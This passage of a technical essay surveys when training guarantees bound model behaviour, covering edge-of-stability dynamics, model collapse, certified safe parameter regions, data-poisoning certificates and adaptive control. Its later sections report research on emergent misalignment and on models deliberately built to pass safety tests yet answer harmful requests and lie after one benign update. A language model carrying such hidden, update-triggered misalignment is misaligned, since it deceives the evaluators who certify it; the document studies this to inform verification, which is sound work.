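Later work has explained much of this. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes a feedback loop that Damian and colleagues identified in 2023. Suppose the parameters alternate between w + xu and w − xu, where w is a slowly moving centre, u the most curved direction and x the size of the swing. The average of the gradients at these two points is the gradient at w plus a term proportional to x², which pushes w towards flatter regions. When the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, the swing grows, which strengthens the push and lowers S. When S is below 2/η, the swing shrinks and S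 slowly rises again. In Marion's model, x grows at the rate (S − 2/η)x, and the resulting equations reproduced the loss spikes of a small vision transformer. The derivation omits higher-order terms, and Marion does not claim that it holds for every loss.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same threshold from a function of two consecutive parameter settings. But the threshold depends on the training rule. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports systematic departures from the predicted value across optimisers such as Adam and AdaGrad, and proposes a corrected formula that removes most of these departures. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several versions of the governing equation, each for a different setting.

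Proofs of convergence in this regime exist only for special cases. Marion's survey covers logistic regression on separable data, simple two-layer networks and diagonal linear networks, and Marion notes that each argument depends on the structure of its loss. *Product-Stability* (2026) adds certain two-parameter losses of the form l(xy). Sharpness is a poor guide to behaviour, as a loss of this form illustrates. If l is ½(xy − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100 respectively. At η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first but not at the second. Both settings have the product 1, so a model that uses only the product behaves identically at either. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects how well a model does on new data.

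### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even if someone solved all these difficulties and proved that the loss converges to its minimum in a particular run, the proof would not establish how the model will behave, because very different models can have the same minimum loss.

Suppose a model estimates a vehicle's speed from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Both sensors worked throughout the training data, so x₁ and x₂ always equalled the true speed. In units where the mean squared speed is 1, the loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Its curvature is 2, so training converges for every step size η below 1, and η = 0.5 reaches zero loss in one step from any starting point.

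Each step changes θ₁ and θ₂ by the same amount, however, so their difference never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (3, −3) ends at (3.5, −2.5). Both models have zero V and zero error on any test data collected while both sensors worked. But if the second sensor fails and reads zero while the vehicle travels at 20 metres a second, the first model estimates 10 and the second model estimates 70.

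*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a single training procedure could return many models that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment. It documents this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes the problem to the training loss, which is an average over data from one source and so cannot determine the model's predictions on data from another. More optimisation does not help, because all of these models are already optimal.

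Even on familiar data, the loss can leave out what matters. If the loss is the fraction of wrong answers, a proof that it ends below 1 in 1,000 is compatible with a model that fails in every emergency, provided emergencies make up fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Weissmann separates how to minimise a given loss from whether the class of models is rich enough and whether the result generalises. Convergence theory deals only with minimising the loss. A guarantee of behaviour needs a separate proof that any model training can reach will meet the specification, for instance one that covers a whole region of parameter space.

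### A supermartingale with a bad outcome

In some cases a supermartingale leads directly to the failure. Suppose someone fits a Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², to some data. They then draw 100 samples from the fitted curve, discard the old data, fit a new Gaussian to the samples, and repeat. Each fit uses maximum likelihood, which picks the μ and σ² that make the samples most probable, so every generation reaches the exact minimum of its loss.

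The maximum-likelihood variance measures the spread of the samples around their own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve they came from. For n = 100 that is 99 per cent, so

E[σ²ₖ₊₁ | the past] = 0.99 σ²ₖ

The variance is thus a non-negative supermartingale that falls on average at every step. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most 10 per cent. This is a sound guarantee against runaway growth. But after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value, and it keeps falling towards zero, so in the limit the model produces the same number every time.

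The expected variance overstates how much variance a typical run keeps. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 13 per cent of its original variance left, but a minority of runs with large variances raise the average to 37 per cent. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyse a version that corrects the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The variance is then a martingale, so its expected value never changes, but the variance still tends to zero with probability 1.

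Repeated multiplication explains how both can be true. If a quantity is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by half at each step, its expected value does not change, but one rise and one fall together leave it at 75 per cent of its starting value. With the corrected variance and 100 samples, a typical run loses much less per generation, but after 1,000 generations it has only about 0.004 per cent of its variance left.

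The mean also drifts, moving in each generation by a random amount with variance σ²/100. Under maximum likelihood, the expected values of these variances are 1 per cent of the original variance, then 0.99 per cent, and so on, and they add up to the original variance. The model therefore ends at a single value that is, on average, as far from the true mean as one random draw from the original data.

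### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this degeneration model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and later models bear little resemblance to the original data. Words disappear in the same way from a simple model that stores only word frequencies. Each word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but a word missing from one generation's sample can never return.

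How fast collapse happens depends on the amount of data. Suresh and colleagues show that a word with m occurrences in the original text survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/k). After 100 generations, this lower bound is about 10 per cent for a word that occurred 10 times and above 99.99 per cent for one that occurred 1,000 times. For the Gaussian with 100 samples, their bound guarantees with 99 per cent probability that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its original value after about 2,760 generations. This number of generations grows in proportion to the number of samples, so collapse could be extremely slow with very large samples.

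Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters over several generations, training each one on text produced by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real data gave a perplexity of 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original data, but keeping a random 10 per cent of that data led to only minor degradation.

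Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept all the data, adding each generation's output to the original set. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose over the generations when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the text accumulated. For models that generate images of faces, error still rose when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the images lost details such as glasses.

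For linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved why accumulation helps. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, the i-th generation adds an error proportional to 1/i², because its data are a shrinking part of the whole, and the sum never exceeds 1.65 times the first term. A data set that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output gives terms of 1/i, whose sum also grows without limit. As in Robbins and Siegmund's theorem, stability depends on whether the errors have a finite sum.

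*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The disagreement is partly about how to define "collapse". In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve the word for an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with an equal amount of purely real data. An error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would have been with only real data. *Position* (2025) adds that an earlier theorem's requirement of a fixed share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the growth of the training set.

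Keeping the original data does not always prevent model collapse either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) construct families of distributions for which maximum likelihood produces an excellent first model from real data. A second model, trained on the original data plus the first model's output, is bad with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows.

They also prove a positive result under stronger assumptions, chiefly that the log-probability of each output varies smoothly with θ and that the data carry information about every direction in parameter space. If n is large enough, the parameters stay within a distance proportional to 1/√n of the true ones with high probability, even as the share of real data goes to zero. The required n grows slightly with the number of generations.

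This distance is directly linked to the model's behaviour, unlike the Gaussian's shrinking variance. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the model gives to any set of outputs differs from the true probability by at most another multiple of 1/√n. That multiple depends on how sharply the log-probabilities can change near the true parameters. Barzilai and Shamir note that for neural networks it would vary with the architecture and the setting.

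## When does a limit on the parameters become a limit on behaviour?

Barzilai and Shamir can convert a distance between parameters into a bound on a model's outputs because their assumptions limit how fast the outputs change with θ. Convergence proofs usually lack such a limit. Let s(θ) be a score that is zero or more exactly when the model meets its specification, and suppose s changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. If the current model has a score of m (its safety margin), then moving its parameters by a distance r leaves a score of at least m − Lr. Every model within a distance m/L of the current one therefore meets the specification, whatever data or training rule produced it.

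Suppose the speed model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ from the previous section is used in a vehicle that travels at up to 50 metres a second. The specification requires the estimate to be wrong by at most 30 metres a second if either sensor fails and reads zero. At (0.5, 0.5) the worst error is 25, so the margin m is 5. The error changes by at most 50 per unit change in the working sensor's parameter, so L is 50 and m/L is 0.1. Every model with both parameters between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore meets the specification. The other zero-loss model, (3.5, −2.5), is far outside this range.

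The radius is smaller than necessary because the single number L must hold for the worst direction. The error with only the first sensor working is 50|1 − θ₁|, and the same formula holds for θ₂, so the specification is true whenever both parameters are between 0.4 and 1.6. That square has 36 times the area of the region the radius covers. It also contains (1.6, 1.6), a model that reports 64 metres a second when both sensors work and the vehicle travels at 20. The guarantee does not rule out this error because the specification does not include the case where both sensors work.

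In a deep network, L is harder to control because weights multiply one another. If a signal passes through 50 weights in turn and each may be 1 per cent too large, the output can be too large by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. With 500 weights, the factor is about 145. Keeping the factor at 1.6 would mean limiting the variation in each of the 500 weights to about 0.1 per cent.

L also depends on the parameter values. In the earlier model that uses only the product xy, a change of 0.01 in y moves the product by 0.01 at (1, 1) but by 0.1 at (10, 0.1).

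### Locally invariant domains

Instead of computing a single radius, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for a large safe region of any suitable shape. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of parameter space that contains the current θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures the model's error on an input x with correct answer y, the average is over the data for the model's original task, and δ is the largest acceptable average error. In the experiments φ is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 would mean every model in T gets at least 90 per cent of cases right.

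A region containing only the current model is valid but permits no updates, so the aim is to find the largest valid region. Searching over all possible shapes is infeasible, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit.

They check a box of parameters with the interval bounds described earlier, except that the parameters now vary and the input stays fixed. Suppose the last layer receives the values 2 and 1, and the two weights for the correct answer lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and between −0.6 and −0.4. The score for that answer is then between 1.2 and 1.8. If no other answer can score as much as 1.2, every model in the box gets this example right. Over a set of examples, the share that pass this test is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box on that set. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running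 the network normally. The bound is pessimistic even when the intervals are exact, because the worst model may be different for each example, whereas an update produces only one model.

To find a large box, the program maximises

size of T + λ(δ − worst-case error in T)

where λ is a penalty that rises while the box breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare. Adjusting the box and λ in turn is called a primal-dual method. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradients cannot follow, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The search may also stop at a box that is slightly too large. For both reasons, the program computes the worst-case accuracy of the finished box afterwards, and the certificate depends only on that calculation.

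Once someone has a certified box of parameter intervals, they can update the model with any data and any algorithm, as long as they reset each parameter that leaves its interval to the nearest limit. For instance, if the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 and training moves the parameter to 0.75, it is reset to 0.6. After several tasks, the parameters have to stay in the overlap of all the earlier boxes, and over a long series of updates that overlap can become too small for the model to learn new tasks.

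An earlier method, from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the model is accurate enough. The paper's motivating example is a car that learns to drive in snow in winter and must not forget how while learning new skills in summer. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the method tends to shrink the intervals to almost nothing and is numerically unstable.

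### How much room do the boxes leave?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of task, including Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR. In Split-MNIST, a network learns to recognise the ten handwritten digits, one pair at a time. All of the network's parameters could change, but it was small, with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. In Split-CIFAR, each task is to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, such as cats and trucks. After the first task, only a small classifier at the end of the network could change, while the 18-layer network in front of it stayed fixed.

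In the text experiments, the classifier was a single linear layer on top of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a passage. The embeddings came from models by OpenAI, Voyage and others. The classifier learned to detect hate speech on one data set and was then updated on five others. A similar experiment took a sentiment classifier for English reviews and updated it on other languages. The language models' parameters did not change, so the certificates concern a linear classifier with fixed inputs. They would no longer apply if the provider replaced the embedding model.

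The paper plots the certified accuracies and describes them as non-trivial but conservative. Actual accuracy on earlier tasks was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, even in the hardest version of Split-MNIST, where the network must distinguish all the digits it has seen without being told which pair an image comes from. Recomputing the box from stored old examples helped considerably in that version. Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the certificate and 16 seconds without it.

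A large box may leave little room for useful learning, because the search can increase the volume by widening intervals for weights that barely matter while the weights needed for the next task stay almost fixed. The most useful boxes therefore appeared early in the search, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save boxes along the way and stop before the volume converges. In the hardest version of Split-MNIST, the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the next task when the box was chosen with no knowledge of that task. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights most important to the old task raised this to 39 per cent, though results varied widely between runs.

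A small sample of data from the next task helped much more. With it, the program could freeze 82.5 per cent of the network's weights while leaving the most important ones for the new task free to change, which gave 73 per cent accuracy. Freezing 95 per cent reduced accuracy to 7 per cent or less. The guarantee holds for any update, but the box is much more useful if its designer can predict the next task.

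Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and uncertainty in an early layer spreads through all the later ones. The search therefore tends to give the early layers very narrow intervals, and in a deep enough network those layers may hardly be able to change.

### The allowance for sampling

The definition of a locally invariant domain refers to an average over all possible data, whereas a program can average only over a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary allowance. With confidence 1 − β, the true average error is at most the sample average plus

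√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

where N is the number of independent examples. For 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence the allowance is 0.048. To guarantee 90 per cent accuracy, a box therefore needs a worst-case accuracy of 94.8 per cent on the sample. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 takes about 23,000 examples.

For rare failures, the formula requires far more examples than necessary. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2.3 million examples, even if none of them fails. A direct calculation gives the same confidence from 4,600 examples with no failures, because the chance of seeing such a sample would be at most about 1 per cent if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or more.

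When N examples each receive the worst score that any model in the box could get, the inequality covers all the models in the box at once, provided the choice of box did not depend on those examples. A search that widens the intervals until the sample only just passes fits the box to the sample, so the allowance doesn't strictly apply, and other examples may already violate the limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for evaluation data held out from training, but they do not describe a further split between the examples that shape the box and those that certify it. In their published algorithm, the training step and the search for the box use the same data set.

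One can easily fix this by drawing a new sample after the search ends and certifying the finished box on it. The Split-MNIST search saves a box every 20 steps for 200 steps, which gives ten boxes. Dividing β by ten allows one to choose any of them after seeing the new sample, and raises the allowance from 0.048 to 0.059.

### SafeAdapt

If a system has few enough states to list, no sampling is needed. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses this to certify controllers trained by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross the ice to a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. A labelling rule marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. Under the specification, the controller's most probable action must be safe in every state where some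 action is unsafe.

The search for a box again requires a smooth score, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability p of the safe actions. If k actions are safe and p is above k/(k + 1), the most likely action is safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1) and the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions out of four, for example, p must exceed 75 per cent. Interval bounds prove that p exceeds the threshold at every listed state for every controller in the box, and clipping keeps the parameters in the box after each update.

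The proof shows that any controller with parameters in the box takes the system from each safe state to another safe state. The safe states are therefore an invariant set on the original map, whatever the agent learns later. This holds only if the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, because an agent that samples its actions will sometimes pick an unsafe one.

The table shows averages over ten runs, each with a different random seed. The new task had the holes or apples in different places. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard method that penalises changes to important parameters but sets no hard limit on those changes.

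| Map | Training on the new task | Critical states with a safe action, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | Unconstrained | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
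| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the small lake, unconstrained training left the agent with a safe action in 88 per cent of the critical states, but only 10 per cent of its runs were safe, because one bad move on the usual route is enough to end in a hole. SafeAdapt kept every run safe without lowering the reward on the new task there, but on the largest lake its constraint lowered the average reward from 1.00 to 0.88. In Poisoned Apple, all the runs on the old task were safe even without a guarantee. With SafeAdapt, the reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, because the certificate doesn't cover reward.

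The certificate also covers only the old map, so it does not show that the agent avoids the holes on the new one. Because each label covers only the next step, a system with momentum needs more careful labels. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall has no safe action left. The theorem excludes such states, so someone would have to label the earlier actions that lead to them as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest getting these labels from a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions while the system runs.

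### Bounding everything that training can reach

A locally invariant domain restricts updates to a region already known to be safe. Abstract gradient training instead leaves the training procedure unchanged and calculates a region that must contain the trained parameters. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues use it in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) to study what an attacker could achieve by tampering with a limited part of the training data.

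Training starts from known parameters, so each parameter's interval has zero width at first. At every step, the program bounds the gradient over every permitted change to the data and every parameter value within the current intervals. It then applies the update rule to these ranges to get the next intervals. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) proves that the final intervals contain every θ that the attacker could produce. If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the training procedure must limit how much any one example can contribute to the gradient, since otherwise the intervals could be infinitely wide.

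The program then passes the final intervals through the network, as it would for a locally invariant domain. If all the models with parameters in those intervals produce the same output for an input, the attacker could not have changed that output. Sosnin and colleagues use the same approach to bound the effect of deleting examples or replacing one person's data. Their proof assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed.

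The main difficulty is that the intervals can grow even when training is stable. With the earlier loss 10θ² and a step size of 0.09, an initial uncertainty of 0.001 shrinks to about 0.0001 in ten steps. Simple interval arithmetic treats θ and its gradient 20θ as independent, so it multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 at each step. After ten steps the interval extends about 30 on either side of zero. Sosnin and colleagues obtain tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can represent such dependencies.

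*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) applies these intervals to the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Classical theorems bound the expected gap when replacing any one training example hardly changes the trained model's losses, because such a model cannot depend much on which examples it happened to be trained on. Abstract gradient training can bound the effect of a replacement for the data set at hand, but the theorems require an average of that effect over data sets that nobody has collected.

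For every k, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore bound the same effect over all data sets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and multiply the bound by a discount e^(−βk). With n examples and β = 1/√n, the expected gap is at most about 5.2 times the largest discounted bound, with 99 per cent confidence. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods, for models up to classification heads on large language models. But the result limits the average gap over possible training sets, not the gap for the particular model deployed. It also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old.

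### Guarantees by architecture

Designers can also build a property into a network's equations so that it holds for all parameter values. For example, a steering network whose output is 30 tanh(z) degrees never turns the wheels by more than 30 degrees, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, give a less obvious example, a layer in which several consumers compete for a fixed amount M of some resource. If f is the amount left free, xⱼ the abundance of consumer j, and σⱼ(f) the extent to which that consumer is occupied, then

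M = f + Σ xⱼσⱼ(f)

Each σⱼ rises with f. If one consumer becomes more abundant, f has to fall, because otherwise the right-hand side would exceed M, and so the other consumers become less occupied. This holds whatever values training gives the parameters inside σⱼ, so the direction of the effect is correct at every training step. When several resources interact, the guarantee needs another condition on the matrix that describes their interactions.

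Khodagholi and colleagues tested the layer on RNA interference, in which target sites compete for a limited pool of a protein. The predicted direction of the effect matched two independent laboratory studies, but the predicted size was not always accurate. At one point the layer predicted 0.71 where the measured value was 0.5.

The stability of a controlled machine is harder to build in because it depends on the machine as well as the network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study controllers whose hidden values η solve the equation η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), where y is the measurement. If the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and there is a limit on how fast the controller's output changes with y. Training can enforce this condition by correcting W after every update. But a controller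 that always outputs zero, which leaves an unstable machine unstable, also satisfies the condition. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore check the stability of every trained controller separately and retrain it if the check fails.

### Narrow updates with wide effects

None of these methods gives a useful L for the general behaviour of a large language model. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest why finding one would be difficult. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers train a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

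The update can be very simple. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds a low-rank matrix to it. At rank one, the added matrix is the product of a column and a row. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which adding a single rank-one matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models.

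However, a low-rank update can still move the parameters a long way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, uses a scaling factor of 256 for its rank-one adapter and 64 for a rank-32 adapter. Such results are therefore compatible with the m/L bound. They are evidence against the looser assumption that an update has narrow effects if its training data are narrow or if it changes the model in only a few directions.

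Limiting the rank of a LoRA adapter can make broad misalignment worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. As the rank increased, broad misalignment fell steadily to almost zero, while the model produced insecure code more often. The paper attributes this to the greater freedom of higher-rank adapters, which lets training teach the narrow skill of writing insecure code separately. Smaller models did not show this pattern, so it seems specific to the larger one.

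Harmful behaviour can also appear abruptly as an adapter's magnitude increases, according to earlier work summarised in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Suppose the share of harmful answers is 1 per cent with the adapter at zero strength, 2 per cent at half strength and 40 per cent at full strength. Someone who estimated L from the first two figures would predict 3 per cent at full strength.

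Which behaviours change is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied between test questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted where it would occur. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong runs that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three separate fine-tunes of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment in each fine-tune, three were in the same locations in all three models. Findings like these could help a designer decide which parameters to restrict most tightly, though they don't yet give a bound.

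### Are there safe regions around a language model?

A "safety basin" is a neighbourhood of an aligned model's parameters in which its behaviour stays safe. Adding random noise to the parameters and testing the result cannot establish that the whole neighbourhood is safe. In a model with a billion parameters, a random step typically has only about 0.003 per cent of its length along any given direction. If one direction is dangerous, a random step would typically have to be some 30,000 times longer than a direct one to go equally far along it. Training does not change the parameters at random, so it may reach unsafe behaviour with a much smaller change than random testing would suggest.

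Another approach is to identify the weights responsible for safe behaviour and freeze them. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) compared four methods for finding such weights, which it calls safety regions. The regions found with different data sets overlapped only slightly or moderately, and the weights they shared did not settle into a stable set. It is therefore unclear which weights to freeze, and freezing the wrong ones would leave safe behaviour unprotected.

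Testing a model's answers also cannot show how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass every possible test of its outputs and still become arbitrarily misaligned after one gradient update on harmless data. To see how, suppose a model's output is (θ + ab)x, with θ = 1 and b = 0. The value of a has no effect on the output for any x, but it does affect the gradient with respect to b.

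The model now takes one training step with x = 1, a correct answer of 0.9, squared-error loss ½(output − answer)² and a step size of 0.01. If a is 0, the output for x = 1 moves from 1 to 0.999. If a is 100, b moves to −0.1, the product ab becomes −10 and the output falls to about −9. Before the update, the two models gave the same output for every input, but the one with a = 100 was far more sensitive to b. An interval that kept b within 0.001 of zero would have limited b's effect on that model's output to 0.1.

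Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), who proved the theorem, also deliberately trained language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, to show the effect. The models passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, but after a single update on ordinary instruction data, they answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have unlearned, and lied. The failure persisted over hundreds of further updates. The experiments do not show how often models develop such a weakness without being trained to, but they rule out certifying future updates from the present model's outputs alone. Bakman and colleagues conclude that a certifier must examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update.

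## Can a controller that keeps learning in use carry a stability proof?

In adaptive control, a branch of control theory, the controller adjusts its own parameters while the machine runs, and the stability proof includes the rule for updating them. A single function V covers both the state and the parameters. Such a proof can show that the state settles on its target even if the parameters never reach their correct values.

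Adaptive control began with autopilots for fast aircraft, whose response to the controls changes greatly with speed and altitude. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early method from 1958, the MIT rule, which moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error, much as gradient descent does. The rule could make the system unstable if there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. In the 1960s several researchers proposed deriving the update from a Lyapunov function instead.

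### An update rule derived from V

Suppose x is a machine's distance from its target, and it changes at the rate ax + u, where u is the control and a is an unknown constant. The controller applies u = −(θ + k)x, where k is a fixed positive number and θ is a parameter that starts at zero. A designer who knew a would set θ = a, and x would then shrink at the rate kx. Without that knowledge, the controller changes θ at the rate γx², where γ sets the speed of learning. Let

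V = ½x² + (a − θ)²/(2γ)

The first term changes at the rate (a − θ − k)x² and the second at the rate −(a − θ)x². The unknown a cancels when we add them, leaving −kx², so V never rises. Nobody can compute V while the machine runs, because it contains a, but the proof only needs to show that V never rises.

So x and θ stay bounded. V can't fall by more than its starting value, so the integral of x² over all time is finite, and since x changes at a limited rate, it must go to zero. But V stops falling once x is zero, whatever the value of θ. With a, k and γ all equal to 1, x² + θ² stays constant, so a run that starts at x = 0.5 ends with θ = 0.5, and one that starts at x = 2 ends with θ = 2. Both runs bring x to zero without θ settling at the true value of 1.

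The machine may behave badly before it settles. If a is 3 and x starts at 0.5, x grows until θ reaches 2, peaking at 2.06, about four times its starting value. This would violate a specification that x must stay below 1, even though the stability proof is correct. Raising γ to 100 cuts the peak to 0.54, but θ then ends at 7.4 instead of 4.1. Faster learning leaves the controller with a higher gain, so it reacts more strongly to the same error.

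### Parameter drift

A constant push d changes the rate of x to ax + u + d. θ can never fall, because x² is never negative, and it can stop rising only if x settles at zero. But the push moves x away from zero, so θ grows without limit, a failure called parameter drift. *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei and French, 2004) analyses this for a wider class of systems that includes this one.

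The drift can be slow. With a, k and γ equal to 1 and d = 0.1, θ is roughly the cube root of 0.03t, where t is the time in seconds. It reaches about 4.8 after an hour, 14 after a day and 98 after a year. Because x is close to 0.1/θ, the error shrinks from about 0.02 after an hour to 0.007 after a day, so anyone watching only the error would conclude that the controller was improving.

In the equations so far, the control acts instantly. Suppose instead that the command passes through an actuator with two successive lags of 0.1 seconds each. A standard stability test shows that the system is then stable only if the total gain θ + k is below 16.2. At the rate above, θ crosses that limit after about 33 hours. The machine then starts to oscillate, which increases x² and makes θ rise faster.

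### The Rohrs counterexamples

Every physical machine is subject to some disturbance and has some lag that its model leaves out. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed that these were enough to undermine the leading adaptive algorithms of the time. The algorithms' stability proofs assumed that the designer knew the relative degree of the machine under control, which determines how much its output lags behind its input at high frequencies. Models of real machines are least accurate at those frequencies.

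Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to a step that all the algorithms share. Each algorithm computes the parameter by multiplying the error by another signal and adding up the product over time. If both signals contain an oscillation at the same frequency, the product usually has a non-zero average, so the parameter keeps growing even when the error is small.

Rohrs and colleagues described two routes to instability. In one, the operator commands an oscillation at a frequency where the plant's output lags by half a cycle. The correction then arrives with the wrong sign and amplifies the oscillation, while the gain keeps rising. In the other, a persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, raises the gain until the neglected dynamics become unstable. They found the second more worrying, because a designer can restrict the commands but cannot isolate the machine from disturbances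 such as the hum of mains electricity.

In the example that became a standard benchmark, the designer models the plant as first-order, but it also has a fast second-order component. The plant's output lags its input by half a cycle at about 16 radians per second, and the loop is stable only for feedback gains below about 17. A fixed controller with a moderate gain would control this plant easily.

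The 1983 paper concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Its examples violate the assumptions of the stability theorems, so they do not contradict the theorems. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* later distinguished five ways adaptive systems become unstable, including drift and adapting too fast. It also proved that, with a modified controller, all signals stay bounded from a large set of starting conditions.

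### What the remedies give up

One remedy is a dead zone, which switches learning off whenever the error is so small that the disturbance alone could cause it. With a disturbance of at most 0.1 and k = 1, the controller stops updating θ when x is within 0.1 of zero. Outside this zone V still falls, so x and θ stay bounded and x ends up in the zone. However, the designer has to know a limit on the disturbance, and x may remain anywhere in the zone even after the disturbance has gone.

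Projection keeps θ within fixed limits, just as clipping keeps a model in its locally invariant domain. With a limit of 5 in the drift example, the gain never exceeds 6, well below the dangerous value of 16.2, and x settles at 0.02. Without a disturbance, x still goes to zero. Projection requires a bound on the unknown a, and there may be no safe limit for θ if the gain needed for the largest possible a would excite the neglected actuator dynamics.

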